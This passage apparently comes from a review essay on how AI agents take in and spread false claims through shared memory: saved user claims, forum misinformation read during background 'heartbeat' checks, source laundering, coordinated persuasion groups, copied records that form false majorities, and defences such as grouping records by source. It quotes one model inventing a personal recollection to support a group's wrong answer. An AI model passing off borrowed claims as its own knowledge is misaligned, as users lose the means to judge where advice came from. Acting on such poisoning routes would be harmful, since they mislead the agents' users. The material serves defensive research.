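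If past endorsement is unnecessary, any agent that regularly searches a shared store and trusts the results already believes records it has never read. Anyone with permission to write to the store could then change the beliefs of every such agent at once. Otto can sensibly trust his notebook without thinking partly because he did the thinking when he wrote in it. His mistakes will still mislead him, as Clark and Chalmers show with a twin who wrongly wrote down 51st Street, but the twin had a chance to check the address first. The sign-up agent had no chance to check the 10 MB claim before it entered the store.

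Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could play the notebook's role, given enough trust, reliance and access. Sutton and Windhorst still think that supporters of the extended mind should deny that Kent remembers, because everything he can say comes from Gray. They add that an external object doesn't remember by itself, just as a black tie worn at a funeral doesn't grieve. On this view, a shared memory store could at most be part of a system that remembers.

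In *Is external memory memory?*, Michaelian (2012) objects that human memory itself lacks most of the features on the list. People retain information that they never believed, and much of what they retain is inaccessible at any given moment. They also judge what comes to mind before believing it, partly by working out where it came from. If this is right, readers shouldn't automatically trust a record even if it qualified as their own memory. Michaelian considers weaker conditions, under which the owner decides what to accept and trusts only some of it, but concludes that notebooks and human memory are different kinds of thing. A notebook serves to preserve information, whereas human memory preserves it in order to construct representations of events.

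### When a reader may rely on a record

Despite these objections, there is still good reason to treat another agent's record as testimony, at least when the reader did not share the writer's experience. The reader should therefore consider the writer before relying on the claim, but need not be suspicious. People ask strangers for the time and believe the answer, because a stranger with a watch is in a good position to know and a mistake would rarely matter. The sign-up agent risked little by splitting one set of documents. If it were about to tell every merchant that the service can't accept large files, it would have more reason to find out how the disputes agent knew.

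Testimony can also deserve more trust than memory. Sutton and Windhorst describe a witness who sees a green car in poor light and remembers it as blue. Someone she trusts tells her it was green, and she later remembers it as green. On the causal theory, only the blue version has the right history to be a memory, but the green version is correct. Similarly, an agent should trust a colleague's careful measurement of the limit over its own vague observation.

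A reader can make this judgement only if it knows that the claim came from someone else. Kent took Gray's story for a memory after forgetting the conversation, and an agent is in much the same position when a store returns a sentence without naming its writer. If the sign-up agent later reads its own note about the limit, that record will have the past endorsement that the original lacked, because the sign-up agent accepted the claim before writing it down. But it accepted the claim on the disputes agent's word, and past endorsement doesn't require an agent to have had its own evidence.

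## How agents come to store what other agents tell them

An agent that receives a claim from another agent can repeat it in the same conversation, save it in memory, or assert it later, when the conversation is no longer in its context window. It can do any one of these without doing the others.

Suppose the disputes agent tells a support agent in a chat that the payments service rejects files over 10 MB. The support agent may agree and advise a merchant to split a file, but save nothing, so the claim is lost when the chat ends. It may save the claim and never retrieve it. Or it may dispute the claim, but software that summarises every chat may save it anyway, and an agent could then assert it in a later session.

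If an agent repeats a claim later in the same conversation, that is only weak evidence that it has stored the claim, because the claim is still in its context. Psychologists question people alone for a similar reason. With an agent, researchers can also open the memory files after the conversation and check whether they contain the claim. They can then start a new session, in which the agent can get the claim only from its files, its weights or the new question.

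In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models in two personal-assistant frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, the software that gives a model its tools, files and schedule. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a claim during a short chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept the agent's files, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. In one task, the user insisted that discarding belongings is never right and described a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent recorded in its user profile that the user preferred this method. When the user asked in the new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

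Agents that had saved the claim relied on it in their later answers in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% for agents that had not. The second figure is surprisingly high because those agents had no trace of the first chat, so the new questions alone must have led them to answers that fitted the claim. A researcher who looked only at the later answers would mistake many of these for memories.

The gap between the two figures may also exaggerate the effect of saving, since an agent may be more likely to save a claim it would have sided with anyway. An experiment with one model, MiniMax-M3, gives more convincing evidence. A strong instruction not to save the claim brought the model's later answers back to the level of runs with empty files.

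Newer models did much better overall. GPT-5.5's later answers relied on the claim in 71% of runs on Hermes-Agent and 53% on OpenClaw, compared with 15% and 13% for GPT-6 Sol. A saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate. The framework that manages a model's notes can also affect how often the model saves a claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved the claim in 73% of runs on Hermes-Agent and 38% on OpenClaw.

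The claims in these tasks came from the agent's own user, and a personal assistant has good reason to write down what its user says, but less reason to record a stranger's forum posts.

### What an agent reads in the background

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, studied OpenClaw agents that read a forum while their users were away. OpenClaw has a feature called the heartbeat, which wakes an agent at intervals to check things such as email, messages and news feeds. In the version they tested, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent read in the background entered the context window it used to answer the user. The chat screen normally showed none of this material.

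The researchers followed false claims through three stages. In the *exposure* stage, the agent reads a false post during a heartbeat. The *memory* stage covers both holding the claim in the current session and saving it to files that outlast the session. In the *behaviour* stage, the claim affects what the agent later tells its user.

The researchers ran the experiments on MissClaw, a private replica of Moltbook, a Reddit-like site whose members are mostly AI agents. The replica kept false posts away from agents on the real site and could be reset between runs. The experiments used five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and nine false claims. Three claims recommended software versions with security flaws, three favoured the riskier of two fictional financial services, and three cited academic papers that do not exist. The posts were ordinary misinformation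 that a person might also believe, and they contained no hidden instructions.

In one experiment, the agent was given a related task right after reading the post, in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary member had written the post, and whether the comments below it all agreed or included some doubt. Both factors affected how often agents followed the post, but apparent consensus mattered more. Agents often followed an ordinary member's post if every comment endorsed it, and doubt in the comments sharply reduced the influence of a moderator's post.

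When a moderator had written the post and everyone agreed, the agent with a "bold" personality gave a misleading answer 61% of the time. The average for all five agents was about 47%, and the "skeptical" agent was misled 17% of the time. Giving the agents a web search tool lowered the average only to about 44%, partly because they didn't always use it.

These figures measure repetition, since the post was still in the context window. To test whether the agents saved what they had read, the researchers gave them unrelated tasks after the heartbeat and then had the user ask them to save their notes. The researchers set the related task in a new session. In another experiment, the agents browsed a feed in which only one post in twenty was false.

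| User's request to save | Saved claim, one post | Misled later, one post | Saved claim, 1 in 20 | Misled later, 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "jot down anything interesting from today" | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Save what you've learned today | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Review the session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

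In the first row, where there was no request to save, no false claim reached the files and no agent was misled in the new session. The agents therefore didn't favour the bad options on their own, and reading the post had no lasting effect unless they saved a note.

The 91% and 76% are peak rates, reached only with the strongest request and a heartbeat that sent the agent straight to the false post. The user never asked the agent to save the post itself, but did ask for a review of the whole session, which is probably more than most users would ask for. With more ordinary posts in the feed, the same request produced rates of 29% and 18%. A search tool in the later session reduced the 76% to 42% and the 18% to 11%. Each percentage seems to come from only 45 runs (nine claims and five agents), so small differences between rows mean little.

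The table also shows that agents sometimes saved a claim without later acting on it. If every misled answer came from a run with a saved claim, about five in six saved claims misled agents that had read a single post, and about three in five misled agents that had browsed the full feed.

#### Source laundering

When a user asks an agent to search, the agent usually links to its source, so the user can see, for example, that advice comes from a forum post. If the agent reads the same post during a heartbeat, it may save the advice in its notes without the link and present it days later as its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this *source laundering*. It gives the user more reason to trust the advice than if they had read the post themselves.

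*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that if a store doesn't record where a memory came from or how its text has changed, a later check can examine only what the memory says, not the evidence for it. For example, an agent that finds "use version 3.2" in its notes can look up version 3.2, but it can't find out that the advice came from a stranger.

The save rates count notes that contain the false claim, whether or not they name the forum, so they don't show how often laundering took place. Mao and colleagues measured something close to laundering and found that in 38.8% of their runs, the saved note stated the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it. A passing opinion might, for example, become a fixed preference or a rule for future tasks. This can happen without the agent concealing anything. An agent asked for "useful findings" can easily leave out the circumstances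 in which it found them because they seem unnecessary.

The experiments used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. In February, a developer proposed removing uneventful heartbeats from the session record. Zhang and colleagues think the risk will remain as long as background reading and the user's conversation share a session. This is plausible, but they did not test the changed version or a second model. Their rates come from an early release running on a small model, so they are better evidence of how a claim can spread than of how often it does now.

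### Answering from a saved summary

In the forum experiments, an agent could decide what to save. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) instead had every agent write a summary, and compared answers given from the summary with answers given during the conversation. Their benchmark, ManBench, is named after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

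Thirteen models answered the 4,838 multiple-choice questions in ManBench, first alone and then after reading messages from other agents who all argued for the same wrong answer. In a generic group, these agents all played the same part. In a role-playing group, one agent proposed the wrong answer, another added invented details, a third agreed, a fourth spoke as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt before agreeing.

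In the short-term condition, the model answered with the messages still in its context. In the long-term condition, it summarised its memory and reasoning, then answered the question again with the summary in place of the messages. "Long-term" here means only that the model no longer had the conversation, not that days or weeks had passed.

The main measure is the reality shift rate:

σ = |W ∩ C| / |C|

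Here C is the set of questions the model answered correctly alone, and W is the set it answered wrongly after reading the group's messages. The shift rate counts only questions in C, so a model that gets 80 questions right alone and then gets 20 of those wrong has a shift rate of 25%.

| Model | Shift rate with the generic group's messages in view | Shift rate from the saved summary |
|---|---|---|
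| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

Twelve of the 13 models had a lower shift rate when they answered from the summary. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, and went wrong on most of the questions it had got right alone. GPT-5 recovered almost completely, but most of the other models recovered only slightly, so a claim that had misled them in the conversation generally remained in their notes.

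The general fall may have happened because writing the summary gave the model a chance to think. In the short-term condition, the instructions allowed it to write only its answer. This explanation is likelier than memory decay, which Xu and colleagues suggest, because the researchers gave the model its own summary back, so nothing in the procedure decays.

GPT-5's other results fit this explanation. It answered 17.6% of the questions wrongly when alone, but only 13.6% when working from its summaries. Its shift rate of 3.0% means that new mistakes made up about 2.4% of all questions, so it must have corrected about 6.5%, more than a third of those it had missed alone. It is unlikely to have learned the right answers from the misleading messages, but a second attempt with written reasoning could have helped.

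Two summaries from the paper show how much the model's answer depends on the wording of its summary. The model was asked how many tails humans have, and the other agents argued for three hidden ones. After the generic group's messages, the model wrote in its summary that the three tails were speculation and that its own knowledge of anatomy pointed to none, and it then answered correctly. After the role-playing group's messages, it wrote that the idea seemed counterintuitive but that the experts' testimony strongly supported it, and it answered three. A summary can therefore preserve an objection as well as a false claim, and the model's next answer tends to match whichever one is preserved.

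The role-playing groups were more persuasive for nine of the 13 models while their messages were in view. Claude 4 Sonnet's shift rate, for example, rose from 15.5% to 35.2%. In tests with different group sizes, the role-playing groups had the most influence with six members. When the groups had nine or more members, the models made fewer errors than they had made alone. The researchers suggest that a large group in perfect agreement looks suspicious.

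For role-playing groups and saved summaries, however, the published results contradict each other. The paper gives GPT-5 a shift rate of 1.7% and an error rate of 39.3%. Even if GPT-5 had repeated all its original mistakes, a shift rate of 1.7% would allow an error rate of at most

17.6% + 0.017 × 82.4% ≈ 19.0%

The results of ten of the 13 models fail this check, and the appendix doesn't explain why. The figures for the other three conditions pass it, so only those are worth using.

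The benchmark also tests general knowledge rather than memory of events, with tasks such as identifying a language, spotting anachronisms and recognising common misconceptions. No agent had witnessed an event that the others then misdescribed, as participants had with the kitchen and the toaster. A model that answers "three tails" has abandoned a piece of general knowledge. The benchmark doesn't show whether it would give way as easily about a test it had run itself, which matters more for agents that work together.

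All 13 models also date from 2025 or earlier. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. Their agents kept private summaries, exchanged messages and searched a simulated web where they could publish articles. When asked directly, the models accepted 0% to 9% of a set of invented claims. After ten rounds with one agent that promoted the claims, they accepted 34% to 96%, with GPT-5.5 at about 50% and Claude Opus 5 at about 40%.

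In a further test with two small models, the agent that had promoted the claims left halfway through, and the other agents' acceptance of them barely changed. This shows that a claim can persist after its source leaves. The test can't show how much the agents' private summaries contributed, because the promoter's articles stayed on the simulated web, where the others could keep finding them.

### Copying earlier solutions

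Agents also store records of how they carried out tasks, and these records can pass on mistakes that nobody has stated as a claim. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that saved past tasks with their solutions and retrieved similar ones as examples for new tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and the third classified attacks on computer networks.

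The researchers found a pattern they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's new solution resembled the stored solution. This is partly expected, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. To test whether errors carried over, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same stored examples but replaced its own past solutions with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When the uncorrected agent saved every run, it also fell further behind the corrected version over time, apparently because it imitated flawed solutions and saved the results as examples for later tasks.

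Saving every solution could therefore be worse than saving nothing new. The hospital agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed set of 100 examples, but only 13.0% when it added all its own solutions. When it kept only the solutions that matched the right answer, its accuracy rose to 38.9%. Imitation is useful when the examples are good, so a developer wouldn't want to train an agent to stop imitating.

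These agents were imitating themselves, and most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Still, an agent that retrieves another agent's solution from a shared store gets the same kind of text as they did, a task followed by an answer. *Memory Contagion* (2026) considers this case. Suppose an agent learns to write long answers because its evaluator scores them higher, and stores its work. A later agent that retrieves this work may start writing long answers too, even though its own evaluator does not score them higher. The paper found that this happens in some systems but not all. It would be hard to catch by checking facts, because every record could be true.

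Many agents also turn past runs into general rules, which gives errors another way to survive. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule, stores a record of what it did, and later draws a new rule from that record. The new rule may contain the old mistake even if the agent didn't see the old rule when writing it. The researchers found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove that one caused the other.

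They also compared agents that kept such rules with agents that wrote a rule for one task and then discarded it. Discarding worked better in all four settings they tested. The improvement ranged from 3 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 28 points for Llama 4 Scout, both on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Keeping its own rules seems to have hurt the weaker model's performance much more.

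*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In one case, the agent could see a wrong rule but not the run it came from, and it followed the rule even though that run contradicted it.

### How far the parallel with people goes

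Agents and people respond to some of the same influences. Zhang and colleagues' agents were more easily misled when all the comments agreed, and the students who read recall sheets falsely remembered more absent objects when four sheets had listed them. In both cases, errors could also reappear after the people or agents responsible had gone.

Thinking independently first can also help both. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to settle on an answer from its own knowledge before considering the others' messages, and to treat those messages as unverified claims. Its shift rate with the generic group fell from 46.0% to 17.8%. But a model can also become too distrustful. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B only on examples of resisting false claims, it learned to reject the group even when the group was right, and it got 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone wrong. Adding examples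 of useful advice to the training reduced this to 1.1%.

The most striking resemblance is in how a model can describe where a claim came from. On a medical question in Xu and colleagues' paper, a model correctly answered that people with a rare disease that turns muscle into bone usually die of lung disease. Five other agents then argued for septicaemia, a severe blood infection. The model switched to their answer and wrote, "I recall learning about myositis ossificans progressive during my studies in pathology." It added that its colleagues' views agreed with what it had learned.

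The model had no studies to recall. In its note, it presents the group's claim as something it already knew, then counts the group as further support. Piaget similarly remembered seeing an attack that he had only heard about. But he had a vivid picture of the scene, whereas the model was following a prompt that asked for a summary of its "memory, thought process, or relevant experience". It may just have written what usually follows such a request. Either way, a later session that reads the note will find the claim recorded as a personal recollection, although it came from a conversation.

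The mechanisms in people and agents differ most in what happens after the conversation. In Edelson and colleagues' experiment, many of people's errors persisted after they learned that the group's answers were random, so their memories had apparently changed. A conversation doesn't change an agent's weights, so if nothing reaches the agent's files, it starts the next session as if the conversation had never happened. This is why Zhang and colleagues' agents were never misled later when they had saved nothing.

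This also changes what a later false statement means. A person who falsely reports seeing a toaster may be complying with a partner, trusting the partner's account or actually remembering a toaster. An agent that repeats a saved claim in a new session has no group present to please, and it doesn't need to misremember anything. It is closer to someone who finds a note in their own handwriting and believes it, not knowing that someone else dictated it.

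Zhang and colleagues compare the loss of sources in agents to the sleeper effect in people, in which information from an unreliable source keeps its influence after people have forgotten how unreliable the source was. In people, this effect depends on forgetting, which usually takes time. An agent can lose the source while writing the note, when the original post is still in its context window and it could still record where the claim came from.

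## Why repeated claims are mistaken for independent evidence

An agent that searches a shared store may find several records that make the same claim. Agreement between sources is normally a good reason to believe something, which is partly why students who read the name of an absent object on four recall sheets so often listed it themselves. But agents save what they read back to the store, so five records may all come from one guess. This apparent agreement among records with a single source is a *false majority*.

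### What a copy adds

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change someone's confidence in a claim. In its odds form, it is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

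Suppose an agent is checking whether a supplier is closing its warehouse. It starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. It then reads in a record that the warehouse is closing, and such a record is three times as likely if the closure is real than if it isn't. The odds rise to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.43.

If five agents found this out separately, each of their reports multiplies the odds by three:

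0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75, a probability of 0.98

Now suppose that only the first agent found anything out and the other four copied its record. They would have written the same sentence whether or not the warehouse was closing, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1:

0.25 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.75, a probability of 0.43

An agent that mistakes the copies for separate reports will be almost certain that the warehouse is closing, when it is more likely to stay open. The agent will also be hard to correct. If a sixth agent finds equally strong evidence that the warehouse is staying open, the probability of closure should fall from 0.43 back to 0.2. The agent that counted the copies will still put it at 0.95, and would need four such reports in total to consider the closure unlikely.

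Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that for someone who already knows whether the warehouse is closing, one agent's report does not help predict another's. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that any number of perfectly correlated votes have the weight of one.

Many reports are only partly independent. For example, two agents may take notes on the same phone call, and one may mishear part of it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such reports are worth when each has a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are independent. They are worth 1.70 independent reports if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and 1.27 if it is 0.6. Even the weaker correlation removes about two-thirds of what the second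 and third reports would have added.

### Whether language models count copies

Some models weigh correlated reports correctly when told about the correlation. Shao and colleagues told each model which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three reports that could never disagree as about 2.9 independent ones.

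An agent that reads a shared store usually has no such description. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how models react to repeated news reports. It used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had little information besides the reports, which seemed to come from different news outlets.

| Reports shown to the model | Llama 3.2 accepted | phi4 accepted | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted |
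|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three identical copies, with a note that they reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 0% |

Identical copies of a claim strongly influenced the two smaller models, but the rise for Gemini was too small to be statistically reliable. Copies were more persuasive when they appeared to come from different outlets. When all three came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Copies in a shared store will often have different agents' names on them, which could make them look like they came from separate sources.

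With ten copies, however, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, so the models weren't multiplying odds. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit.

Gemini overcorrected in response to the note by rejecting every claim. Three reprints of a story are no weaker as evidence than one report, and Gemini accepted a single report 64% of the time, so the note gave it no reason to reject them all. When it could also answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim, which is more sensible. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

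Rewording makes copies harder to recognise. Most models discount exact repetitions, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), but agents tend to summarise what they read. A text-comparison program that Metales and colleagues tested linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten. A store that uses this kind of program to remove duplicates would catch pasted records but miss paraphrased ones.

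### Four reasons for agreement

Five records that say the warehouse is closing could have come about in four ways.

| Reason for agreement | What happened | What the fifth record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate observation | Each agent asked a different employee | As much as the first |
| Copying | One agent asked an employee, and the others saved its record again | Nothing |
| Common source or prompt | All five read the same article, or a developer put the claim in their instructions | Almost nothing, except some assurance that the agents read it correctly |
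| Common model | Each read a different ambiguous email, and the same model misread them all | Little, if the model makes this mistake often |

Agents with a common source may never have read one another's records, so the problem won't show up in a log of who read what in the store. Each agent can truthfully say that it saw the evidence for itself. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that read the same feed. They accepted a rumour more than half of the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original posts reviewed the matter. Agents can give different explanations for the same conclusion and still rely on the same unverified connection between two posts.

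*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) measured how much it helps to know whether reports share an origin. It compared two methods of combining sixteen reports into an estimate with a margin of error. One treated the reports as independent, and the other used accurate information about their provenance. When all sixteen reports came from one piece of evidence, the first method was overconfident. The true value fell within its margin of error 40% of the time, compared with 86% for the method that used provenance. When each report had its own evidence, the figure was 93% for both methods.

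### Models that make the same mistakes

Agents can make the same mistakes even when each uses a different model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000. In the smaller group, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%.

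Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models can be expected to share more mistakes than random choice would produce. But the differences between models suggest that this isn't the only reason. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore leave fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing answers.

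A model's name also doesn't reliably show whether it is independent of other models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli calculated the average correlation φ between the errors of each pair and used a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of votes among k judges:

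effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes (1/0.391).

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong about one time in eleven. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

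The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions. Shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, though. Kohli's adjustment for how much people disagreed about each item accounted for only 6.8% of it, and the panel was again worth about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

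The problem resembles the effect of word lists that lead most people to falsely remember the related word *window*. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when agents interpret their evidence in the same way, no statistic calculated from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from an incorrect one. Someone has to check the answers against a judgement from outside the group, for example by calling the warehouse.

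### How this differs from an information cascade

Economists use informational cascades to explain how sensible people can follow one another into a mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which it is best for someone to copy earlier people's actions whatever their own information suggests.

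In the basic model, people in a queue decide in turn whether to adopt something new, such as a product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one private clue and can see what the people ahead chose, but not their clues. Suppose each clue is right 75% of the time, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3, like the warehouse reports.

The first person follows her clue and buys. The second also buys if his clue is favourable. If it is unfavourable, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. His purchase is therefore weaker evidence than hers, with a likelihood ratio of

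(0.75 + 0.25/2) / (0.25 + 0.75/2) = 1.4

After two purchases, the third person faces odds of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 that the product is good. An unfavourable clue would only reduce these to 1.4, so she buys whatever her clue is. The fourth person knows this and learns nothing from her purchase. He therefore faces the same odds as she did and also buys whatever his clue is, as does everyone after him.

The people in the queue each reason correctly, yet they settle on the wrong choice about 19% of the time, only a little less often than the 25% for a person acting alone. If they could see one another's clues, the people in a long queue would almost always choose correctly.

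An agent that counts each copy in a shared store as new evidence gives other agents' records far too much weight, whereas people in a cascade ignore their own evidence but weigh other people's correctly. The hundredth person in the queue knows that 97 of the 99 earlier purchases are uninformative, so she is only about 81% confident before looking at her own clue. An agent that treats 99 matching records as independent will be practically certain.

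The two mistakes also differ in how easily they can be corrected. One public report against the product, as reliable as a private clue, lowers the odds in the queue from 4.2 to 1.4. The next person with an unfavourable clue will then refuse to buy, and the cascade ends. The same report would hardly affect an agent that had counted 99 copies as independent evidence.

Language models may be prone to both errors. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), models gave too much weight to private clues that went against their prior beliefs, which made them slower than ideal reasoners to join a cascade. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found strong herding in a task more like reading a busy memory store. Agents chose songs to recommend after seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. With the titles in random order,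 these counts moved the models' choices away from their independent preferences about nine times as far as in an earlier experiment with people. More capable models were less susceptible. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs while the models read lyrics. The task also has no correct answer, since no song is objectively the best.

Cascades are easier to avoid in a shared store than in a queue of strangers, because agents can save their evidence along with their conclusions. A later agent can then see that evidence directly.

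### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

When nobody has recorded who copied whom, shared mistakes can provide a clue. A teacher who finds the same correct answers on two exam papers has little reason to suspect copying, but the same unusual wrong answers suggest that one student copied from the other. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a method for databases that disagree.

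In one example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Database 1 is right about everyone. Database 3 is wrong about three people, and databases 4 and 5 repeat those errors because they copied most of their entries from it. A simple majority vote therefore gets three of the five employers wrong.

To see how much a shared mistake reveals, suppose that a database is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has ten possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent databases will give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2²/10 = 0.004. If one copies from the other, the probability is

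0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.161

Each shared mistake multiplies the odds that one database copied the other by about 40. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, because accurate databases agree even without copying, and a disagreement multiplies them by 0.2. Databases 3 and 4 share three mistakes and two correct answers, which multiplies the odds by about 94,000. Databases 1 and 2 share three correct answers and disagree twice, which lowers the odds to about 7% of their starting value.

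Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are mistakes, but the vote that identifies mistakes has to account for who copied. Dong and colleagues handle this circularity by repeating both steps. Their program estimates the chance of copying for each pair of databases, gives likely copiers less weight, votes again, and uses the result to re-estimate the copying. In the example, this corrects two of the three errors. The program corrects the third when it also gives more weight to databases that seem accurate overall.

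The same approach could work for agents, and *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests it among other rules for admitting claims. The approach compares facts rather than wording, so a paraphrase wouldn't hide a copied mistake as long as the program could still recognise the claim. But it needs agents that have answered many of the same questions. Two agents that have each written one note about a warehouse don't provide enough overlap.

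Shared mistakes also can't always show what caused them. Many people may give the same outdated address without copying, and two agents on the same model may make the same unusual error independently. The program would probably flag these agents as copying. Reducing their combined weight would be correct, but the program would misidentify the source of the error, which matters to anyone who wants to correct the original record.

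### Grouping records by their evidence

*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA), a system designed for agents with conflicting memories. CAMA retrieves ten records and groups them by the evidence behind them before choosing between the possible answers.

How records are grouped depends on the question. For example, two notes on one phone call count as one piece of evidence about whether the warehouse is closing, but they may answer different parts of a question about the closing date and the new address. A trained neural network estimates how strongly each record belongs to each group. Recorded links between records influence its estimates but don't determine them.

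CAMA then calculates the effective number of sources:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁ is the first group's share of the evidence, p₂ is the second group's share, and so on. The system measures how strongly a group is present by its single best-matching record, so further copies don't increase the group's share. If a search returns five copies of one record and one independent record, there are two groups with a share of one half each:

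N = 1 / (½² + ½²) = 2

If the shares depended on the number of records, they would be 5/6 and 1/6, and N would be about 1.4. The copies would make the independent record look less important even after the system had identified them as copies.

An agent can't tell which group to believe from the number 2 alone. CAMA averages the support for each answer within a group, then gives more weight to groups whose records come from direct observation or from agents that have been reliable before. It therefore weighs the five copies as one source against the sixth record.

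The first search may also have missed records, so CAMA can take up to three more steps. Each step either searches again in different words or follows a record's link to its parent record. For example, a sales agent and a delivery agent may both have written that the warehouse is closing, in notes that look unrelated. If the notes link back to the same parent, CAMA groups them, and the effective number of sources falls from two to one. A new search may instead find independent evidence that the copies had crowded out of the first results.

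Lin and colleagues ran the system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tested it on MemoryAgentBench, a set of tasks in which an agent must handle information that changes over time. They looked at cases where copies of a wrong answer outnumbered the independent records supporting the right one. They also measured how often adding copies changed the system's answer.

| Method | Correct minority recovered | Answer changed by added copies |
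|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| Plain retrieval | 38.7% | 41.2% |
| CAMA without grouping | 48.2% | 32.7% |
| CAMA without tracing to parents | 64.8% | 15.2% |
| Full CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% |

A strict count of the records would almost never recover an outnumbered answer. The majority-vote method calls the model five times per question and probably leaves some of the judgement to it. The best competing system, in which several agents retrieve and compare conflicting evidence, recovered 60.7% and needed more than twice as many model calls as CAMA.

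Grouping made the largest difference, and tracing added about six percentage points. But the researchers made the copies themselves by paraphrasing and summarising existing records, and they recorded a link from every copy to its original. An ordinary store will be missing some of these links. CAMA still recovered 63.4% when it grouped records without using the links. But the network had probably learned from copies made in the same way as those in the test, so it might do worse on the looser borrowing that happens when agents work together.

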